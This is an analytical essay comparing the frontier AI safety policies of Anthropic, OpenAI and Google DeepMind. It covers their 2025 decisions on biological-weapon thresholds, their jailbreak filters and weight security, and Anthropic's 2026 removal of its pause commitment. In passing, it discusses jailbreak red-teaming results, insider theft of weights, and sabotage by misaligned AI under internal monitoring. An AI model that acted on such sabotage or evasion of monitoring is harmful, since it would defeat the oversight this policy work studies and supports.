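In the two weeks before the rival's launch, each company could probably release something. Anthropic would need crude filters and sufficiently secure servers, OpenAI would need its chief executive to accept the risk, and Google DeepMind would need an approved safety case. The policies differ much more over the successor. Anthropic would have to pause its training if the new model caught up before the security was ready, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind could continue training.

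| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the threshold | High: describes the attacker's skills, time and funding | Fairly high: describes a novice and a 2021 baseline | Low: depends on an estimate of expected harm |
| Specificity: the protections | Fairly high: seven criteria against misuse, four against theft | Medium: lists security practices and examples of safeguards | Low for misuse, medium for security |
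| Stringency: protections are late | High: equivalent substitutes or withdrawal; possible deletion and a training pause | Medium: no release until the risk is low enough; no pause | Medium: no release without an approved safety case; no pause |
| Stringency: most extreme thresholds | Unclear: the protections have no definition yet | High: halt development | Low: recommends strong security if the whole field adopts it |
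| Discretion | Medium: two officers judge whether protections meet the standard | High: chief executive may accept remaining risk, but the board may reverse the decision | High: unnamed body decides, and the conditions are only examples |

Anthropic's policy was stricter than the other two on the burden of proof. If tests left serious doubt, Anthropic had to add protections, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind could keep investigating. The policy was also stricter about stolen weights. Only Anthropic had to isolate or delete a model it could not secure, and only Anthropic had to stop training comparable models at the level where a novice could get significant help. OpenAI had to halt only at the much higher Critical threshold.

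Anthropic's policy also gave nobody a general power to accept excess risk. This counts in its favor, although less than it might seem, because the same two officers judged the tests, the safeguards and the substitutes for the safeguards. If they called a weak filter an equivalent substitute, the policy gave nobody a stated right to stop them, but they would have had to make that claim to the board and the Trust.

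Other passages, including many of the criteria for safeguards, mostly added length. In its security standard, for example, Anthropic estimated that roughly 5–10% of employees would work on security or related tasks. That figure is easy to check, but Anthropic only "expected" to need that many people, so a share of 4% would not have broken a promise. Security could also have been poor even if the share had reached 10%.

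Anthropic's policy specified which reports the board and the Trust would receive and when, but it gave neither body a veto over a launch. One sentence in OpenAI's framework let its board reverse a decision. OpenAI's shorter text was stricter on that point and on halting work at the most extreme thresholds.

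## How the three companies acted when models neared the biological weapons threshold in 2025

All three companies faced a milder version of this case in 2025. Within eleven weeks, each released a model that it could not confidently say was below its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, on 17 July. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once, on 1 August. Each company had new protections ready by launch day, unlike the company in the hypothetical case.

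Anthropic was working under version 2.2 of its policy, which was then eight days old, and OpenAI was working under version 2 of its framework. Google DeepMind was still using version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025.

### Mixed test results

Anthropic published the most detailed evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical document, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude group 63%, about 2.5 times as high, though every participant made critical mistakes.

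Anthropic's analysis had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That judgment was reasonable because the groups were so small. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, and if the internet group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been above 3. No model could have reached a ratio of 5, because the internet group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

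| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable at up to 2.8 times the internet group's score | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, like the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
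| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not met |
| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its decision about Claude Opus 4. The test thresholds alone do not explain it, because the model passed the upper threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the expert average on the image questions, yet Anthropic released it with ordinary ASL-2 protections.

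Anthropic also used its judgment on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family. The model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic had other evidence, including Deloitte's view that the model performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7, and kept it at ASL-2. But Anthropic had run the planning trial on an earlier, probably weaker version, and it still planned further work. Outsiders could see from the numbers what Anthropic had considered, but its staff decided how much each one counted.

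OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the model with human scientists but gives no score at which it would count as High in biology. The model scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, but it beat the 80th-percentile expert on obscure practical knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought it might reduce days of research to minutes, but they found errors that could set a moderately experienced attacker back by months.

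OpenAI's previous models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it based its decision on the reasoning that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold, because a company that looked only at the latest improvement might never find one large enough to matter.

Google DeepMind disclosed the least. A model reached its critical level if it could give a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored higher than its predecessors on three outside sets of multiple-choice questions, and that experts found its longer answers more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, which under its *Frontier Safety Framework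 Version 2.0* means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company said it needed more study to decide whether the model had already reached that level, and it withheld its threat models to prevent misuse.

### Acting before the answer was clear

None of the companies declared that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic added in its announcement that it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision by saying the company was unsure whether it could rule out "uplifting a novice terrorist".

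Anthropic called its decision a precaution, but the burden of proof in its policy left it little choice. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it would have time to refine them before its policy required them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such rule about the burden of proof, but they made the same choice. OpenAI acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High, the first of its products to get that label for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called this a "significant step". In August, OpenAI took the same approach to the reasoning model in GPT-5. Google DeepMind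 (2025) wrote in September that its standard development process includes adding protections before a model reaches a critical level.

The strictest part of Anthropic's policy therefore made no visible difference to the outcome in this case. Companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have been following Anthropic's example, since they acted two months later. But OpenAI said its safeguards built on more than a year of work, which means that much of that work must have begun before Anthropic's announcement.

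### Nearly the same filters

Anthropic's main new defense against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each prompt and answer and block dangerous material as the model produces it. Staff wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated synthetic examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

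Anthropic mainly tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many different questions. Its experts had advised that an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period, so a single leaked fact mattered much less than a jailbreak that kept working.

OpenAI built a similar system. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then classifies whether the content is too dangerous to show. The system checks all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including what the agent sends to and receives from tools.

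OpenAI's measures can be set against the seven criteria in Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard, although nothing obliged OpenAI to meet them.

| Anthropic's criterion | Anthropic's measures | OpenAI's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Map the threats | Consulted biosecurity experts | Mapped the steps to a weapon with outside experts |
| Several layers of defense | Classifiers, later monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Safety training, two-stage monitoring, account bans |
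| Red-teaming | During research and before release | 16 testers with relevant PhDs, plus the research group FAR.AI |
| Prompt repairs | Retrains classifiers, within days to weeks | A dedicated team reproduces and patches jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Offline checks and searches of online forums | Automated and human review, social media monitoring |
| Trusted users | Exemptions for vetted organizations | A program still in preparation |
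| Partners' systems | The same classifiers on every platform | OpenAI ran the product itself |

OpenAI's actions closely matched Anthropic's, and in one respect OpenAI gave outsiders more to check. It reported that its fast classifier caught 96% of biology content and that its slower model caught 84% of dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. If the two stages failed independently, together they would catch about 80% of such material, and the model's own refusals would stop some of the rest. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for its classifiers in its activation report, which refers readers to a separate report on safeguards.

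OpenAI also disclosed failures. Its 16 testers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI said it had either fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. FAR.AI found three ways to partly bypass the defenses in 40 hours of testing.

Anthropic did not always provide evidence as detailed as its criteria. Its policy's monitoring criterion required it to specify in advance what results would show that the risk remained acceptable. Under the monitoring heading in its activation report, Anthropic listed its monitoring, reward program and intelligence gathering, but did not specify any such results.

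Google DeepMind described the same general types of protection, giving a few lines each to blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use, restricting abusive accounts and testing against jailbreaks. It said an internal safety case showed that these measures addressed the risks it had identified. Readers could not judge from this how similar its filters were to the other companies'.

### Security and disclosure

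The companies differed more on security. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls to protect Claude Opus 4's weights, and described many of them. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important changes.

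The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic described its version as preliminary and said that building the limits had been a "forcing function", because engineers first had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

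Anthropic's policy also seems to have affected how it prepared. In October 2024, seven months before the May 2025 launch, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3. They included both real-time classifiers and slower monitoring, rapid repair of jailbreaks, a rule that a second person must approve access to model weights, and a ban on unapproved software. All of these were in place in May. The policy's estimate that 5–10% of staff would need to work on security may also have had an effect. Anthropic reported 5.2% and said this fulfilled the commitment. That figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic hired people to reach 5% or counted generously.

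OpenAI wrote much less about security. It mentioned but did not describe additional controls against theft of a version of the model without safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published the following week, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own High security standard, and said the standard was so vague that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Google DeepMind said its security already matched level 2 on RAND's scale, as its framework recommended, so the alert required no upgrade.

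Anthropic committed itself to much more than OpenAI did and gave outsiders more to question. The documents can't show that Anthropic protected its weights better, because OpenAI may have had excellent security that it chose not to describe.

Anthropic's policy also required it to publish summaries of its findings when it released a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs promptly on these occasions too, but neither had done so consistently that year. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that further safety information was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published a card a week later. Google DeepMind later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was its first model to reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had published the system card for Deep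 Research, a research tool, weeks late. In November, Google DeepMind disclosed more about its safety tests in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

### Three amendments before the first use of ASL-3

By the time Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard, it had amended its policy three times.

Anthropic first amended its policy in October 2024, after finding four lapses in a review. Three were the late tests, the missing techniques and the neglected safety margin from the policy's first year. In the fourth, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the three-day delay but harder to check for the missing techniques.

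Anthropic responded by promising to track compliance better and by loosening several rules. Version 2.0 of its scaling policy no longer named particular tests or required staff to use computing power equal to 1% of a model's to draw out its abilities. It also replaced specific ASL-3 safeguards with broader descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. Claude Opus 4 therefore had to meet a less prescriptive standard than Anthropic had first written.

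The second amendment to Anthropic's scaling policy, version 2.1, took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic added CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programs, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. It also dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model.

It is unclear whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. It tested Claude Opus 4 for ASL-4 abilities and concluded that the model was far below that level. But it described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary, and one of its three biological tests for that level had no clear pass mark. Under the old wording, critics could have argued that the tests for the next level were still undefined.

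The third amendment concerned theft by employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) promised, in a footnote, controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

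Anthropic defined basic and sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. A researcher who can request an afternoon's access therefore counts as sophisticated, even if they know little about stealing data. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal a model. The new footnote was more specific than the old one because it defined its terms, but it was less stringent.

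Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to allow this. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which does not require stolen weights.

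The argument about biological weapons is only partly convincing. A single employee could publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable computers could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" at the center of its threat model. Having fewer possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it does not limit how many people could use the stolen weights. Anthropic did keep some protection against these employees, since anyone requesting access needed a colleague's approval. Its case is stronger if that approval system works and its staff are trustworthy.

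An essay posted on launch day was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The word "quietly" is partly fair for the insider change. Anthropic published a marked-up copy and explained its reasons, but in its public log it described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

### How much the wording accounts for

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim that its policy forces staff to do safety work comes from its work on security. The company had a written standard to prepare for, published its plans months in advance and later reported on each criterion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have done comparable work, but they gave much less evidence of it.

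The filters are weaker evidence that detail made Anthropic's policy stricter. OpenAI built almost the same set under a framework that prescribed much less, so Anthropic would probably have built something similar without its seven criteria. The three decisions also don't show what a company would do if safety required a long delay, because each company had its filters ready and none reported postponing its launch to finish them.

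Protection against insiders was a harder case. Anthropic changed the text before the standard first applied. Its technical reasons may have been sincere, since security staff often discover what a requirement means only when they try to meet it. Anthropic could also have left the footnote alone and interpreted "most insider risk" generously. By amending it, Anthropic let outsiders compare the two versions and see which employees it had excluded. Still, the timing suggests that the March wording would have been difficult or expensive to satisfy. Anthropic could have addressed that suspicion by stating whether its controls met the March wording, but it did not do so in its log or its activation report.

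## The 2026 rewrites and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Nine months after narrowing its promise on insiders, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it set out a standard for the whole industry that calls for much stronger protection against insiders than Anthropic had ever promised, but it did not promise to meet that standard. Under the standard, once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The controls should also restrain the chief executive.

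Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to put the required protections in place or stop training and releasing more dangerous models. Version 3.0 kept the demanding standards but moved most of them into a list of recommendations, and it withdrew the promise to stop.

### Promises and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, keeps the layout of version 3.0. It lists four dangerous abilities or uses of AI. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions, and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

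| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping well-funded teams make novel ones | The same strength of protection for a wider set of uses, plus advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, with security near level 4 on RAND's scale |
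| Misaligned AI in sensitive positions | Public reports on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Security research, activity logs, alignment tests, red-teaming and reviewed reports | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, insiders and the models themselves |

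The "strong argument" replaces the fixed tiers. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for existing protections, but it no longer plans to define ASL-4 or ASL-5. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. It would prefer that outside bodies decide which arguments are adequate, but until such bodies exist, each company judges its own.

The security requirements changed the most. For the most advanced research threshold, version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by state-level attackers. The nearest equivalent, RAND's level 4, is now a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan is to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security. These projects could fail and leave the weights as exposed as before without Anthropic breaching the policy.

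The policy also covers less than it used to. Its thresholds no longer mention nuclear or radiological weapons. Version 1.0 counted thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, but Anthropic now uses the term for "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a vaguer description of much greater harm.

The first row of the table still contains one firm promise, that Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust" as the first classifiers it built for ASL-3. This rule is useful because staff can attack the old and new filters with the same jailbreaks and compare the results. The security half of the promise is harder to check because the policy's summary mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls".

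### Reports and goals in place of a duty to stop

In place of version 2.2's requirement to pause, version 3.0 mostly requires Anthropic to explain itself. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. Readers should therefore find out if it falls short of that standard. Anthropic hopes that publicizing such gaps will help persuade governments to act.

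In the August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims and grades its confidence in them. It considers its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a flaw, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the analysis could be wrong and includes a review of it by Claude. Critics can now find the weakest step in the argument much more easily than under version 2.2, which entitled the public only to summaries.

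A Risk Report only loosely constrains what Anthropic does later. Anthropic must either keep to the protections it described or track and report noteworthy departures from them. For example, if it reported that it monitored all internal use of a model and then stopped monitoring a tenth of that use to save money, it could comply by disclosing the change in its next report. It would also need to have made a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

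The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains some of the most exact language Anthropic has published. One goal, set in February 2026, was about finding jailbreaks that defeat the filters for chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic's internal method was to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, and a written report was to compare the two. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it met the goal in October. But missing the goal would not have broken Anthropic's policy, because Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

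Anthropic can also change the goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. Some goals were modest to begin with. One was to launch the security research projects. Anthropic had done so by 2 April, when it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the research itself. Another, in the October edition of the Roadmap, is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

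The Roadmap may still help Anthropic get work done. Anthropic says the Roadmap's goals should push several teams to cooperate on projects that conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A public deadline can do that even without a penalty for missing it, but only for work that Anthropic has already decided to attempt.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in under five months, and some of the changes gave outsiders more power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its powers over outside reviews in April, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report.

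Other changes loosened the internal checks. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises that report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the rest. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Version 3.0 also said that "separate internal reviewers" would criticize each report. The current text says that Anthropic will "solicit" internal feedback and no longer requires the reviewers to be separate from the people who wrote the draft.

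The threshold for novel weapons shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision clarifies the policy or weakens it. Under the February version, a model crossed it if it significantly helped, for example, a moderately funded team of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists and let the team carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. The threshold now requires less damage but more help from the model. The new wording is more specific, since Anthropic describes the team's budget and training as well as the expert it lacks, but whether it is more cautious depends on what future models can do.

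Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that one way of crossing the threshold requires overall progress to speed up. A model would not cross it this way if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the total pace the same. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. A model would still cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

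### How the competitor clauses grew

All three companies have reserved some room to respond to rivals. Anthropic's first exception was very narrow. Under version 1.0, the company could substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would have had to consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

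The footnote in Anthropic's second policy was much broader, since any rival's poorly protected model could trigger it and Anthropic did not have to consult a government. But the ordinary requirements applied unless Anthropic invoked the footnote, and invoking it meant publicly admitting the danger.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause on competitors' safeguards came with more conditions than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has no separate clause because its staff can already consider competitors' safeguards in ordinary decisions. It can therefore rely on a competitor's conduct without invoking an exception or announcing it.

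Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy required safeguards by default and made an exception for competition. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no general duty to delay, but competitors' behavior can create one. An appendix sets out three cases.

| What Anthropic has to know | What it then has to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
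| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could add at a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

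A model counts as "highly capable" when it has passed the threshold for automated research. Even a model that is very good at helping amateurs make biological weapons cannot trigger a mandatory delay unless it has also passed that threshold.

The first two cases leave a wide gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a highly capable model, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is under control. Neither case requires Anthropic to wait, because it is not in the lead and not every competitor is safe. A close race would look roughly like this. Even when the first case applies, the size of the lead limits the delay, so a company two months ahead would have to wait about two months at most.

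Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies, and says it will use its best judgment. The burden of proof has moved since version 2.2, which required Anthropic to add protections if there was serious doubt about a model's abilities. The appendix requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies before Anthropic has to delay at all, so Anthropic can usually carry on when in doubt.

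Anthropic did add a check that the old footnote lacked. If its case for going ahead relies largely on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The essay *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* gives a reason to discount the board's approval, quoting an assessment that directors chosen by the Trust will face much the same incentives as the other directors. The Trust's approval is more independent, but nobody outside Anthropic can require its officers to admit that their case relies on the risks rivals pose.

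### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stops to build protections while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated the remark.

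The argument is strongest for misuse. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so if a rival already sells one with weak filters, Anthropic achieves little by withholding its own. The argument is weaker for models that might escape human control. Suppose three companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe by itself. If one company stops, the combined chance falls from about 3% to about 2%, even though the other two continue. To justify continuing as well, that company has to believe that competing will reduce the risk from its rivals' models by more than its own model adds. Anthropic may be right to believe this about itself, but every developer has a motive to reach the same conclusion, and outsiders can't easily test it.

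Version 2.2 had already dealt with part of the problem Anthropic feared, in which it paused while careless competitors moved ahead. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival behaved dangerously. The February rewrite removed the need to show that a rival had done so. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to meet some of the higher standards. It cited RAND's finding that level 5 security, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This finding is a good reason not to promise level 5, but it does not show that level 4 is out of reach, and the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly level 4. Anthropic also reported that it had put ASL-3 in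 place at a reasonable cost, so the promise it withdrew had been affordable up to then, though Anthropic expected it to become expensive.

Anthropic's experience with thresholds was more discouraging. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but an unclear result gave them little reason to.

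This explains why thresholds failed as a way to persuade others. It does less to explain why Anthropic should release itself from its own commitment, since version 2.2 already called for adding the protections when results were unclear, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

A better argument for the rewrite is that companies might assess their models more honestly if crossing a threshold had less severe consequences. If a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can halt training, a company's officers have a strong reason not to make that finding. They can interpret the tests generously, or define the next tier of protections so that it is easy to reach. Anthropic said it had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that would make compliance easy, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

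The record before the rewrite is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". A company trying to avoid a threshold's obligations might write that, but so might one that was honestly unsure. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. In November, it announced that it had met its research threshold under the new policy, which imposed lighter obligations than a comparable finding would have under version 2.2.

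Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of such policies was to influence regulation. He argued that this never depended on ironclad commitments from companies, because lawmakers can adopt a safeguard that firms widely use or publicly support. He had hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong. If it was weak, they might be the best protection available.

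Karnofsky's point about regulation is persuasive, because a legislator can copy a good practice from a company that never promised to keep it. But his second scenario is a problem for the rewrite. Anthropic described the political climate as hostile to regulation, and if voluntary policies are the best protection available in such a climate, it matters more whether a company can drop them.

### A promise presented as firm

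Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had taken credit for a commitment and then withdrawn it before it became hard to keep. PC Gamer called the pause Anthropic's "defining safety promise", and Anthropic had encouraged that view, for example in its 2023 reply to the British government. When Anthropic loosened many of its testing rules in October 2024, it wrote in its change log that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Employees, customers and officials who relied on those statements had no obvious reason to think the promise depended on what other companies did.

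Anthropic accurately says in its defense that it always called the RSP a living document, and the board had the power to change any part of it. Anthropic also gave its reasons openly, which is more than Google DeepMind did when it removed its own sentence about putting development on hold. But the RSP's central promise lapsed because rivals did not copy it, which is different from the company revising the policy as it learns about testing. The 2023 text had told readers to expect an exception only in an extreme emergency.

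In their analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund credit frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the original policy had an effect that outlasts its text. But they also trace the original commitments through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic reaffirmed the pause commitment in each of these revisions, so it is difficult to describe it as an early experiment that the company had quietly outgrown.

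The critics have the stronger argument about how binding Anthropic's policy is. The pause commitment was the strictest rule in any of the three policies, but Anthropic needed only a board vote to remove it and got some bad press for doing so.

### Pausing without a promise

Nine months later, Anthropic held back models anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could catch up. The announcement came in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), gave the details:

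- Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.
- It had held back some new models because internal tests found that its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them.
- It had limited the use of another model inside the company while it improved monitoring and security.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

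Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called these steps "voluntary and unilateral". He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thought companies had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

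A supporter of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic did roughly what the old policy would have demanded, without a rule forcing it to. After stating in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, Anthropic stopped a release because its filters were not ready and accepted a training delay that probably cost a great deal.

Anthropic decided that a pause was needed, chose six weeks as the minimum and can decide when to resume. Nobody else could have required the company to pause. The 14-day wait is exact and easy for employees to check, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He argues that voluntary restraint cannot solve the problem because a single careless company can put everyone at risk. By his reasoning, a pause that depends on one company's judgment is an incomplete safeguard.

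### The rivals' texts in 2026

OpenAI's rules have also been changing, but across several documents. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first time it had placed a model at that level in any area. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for its release.

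Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

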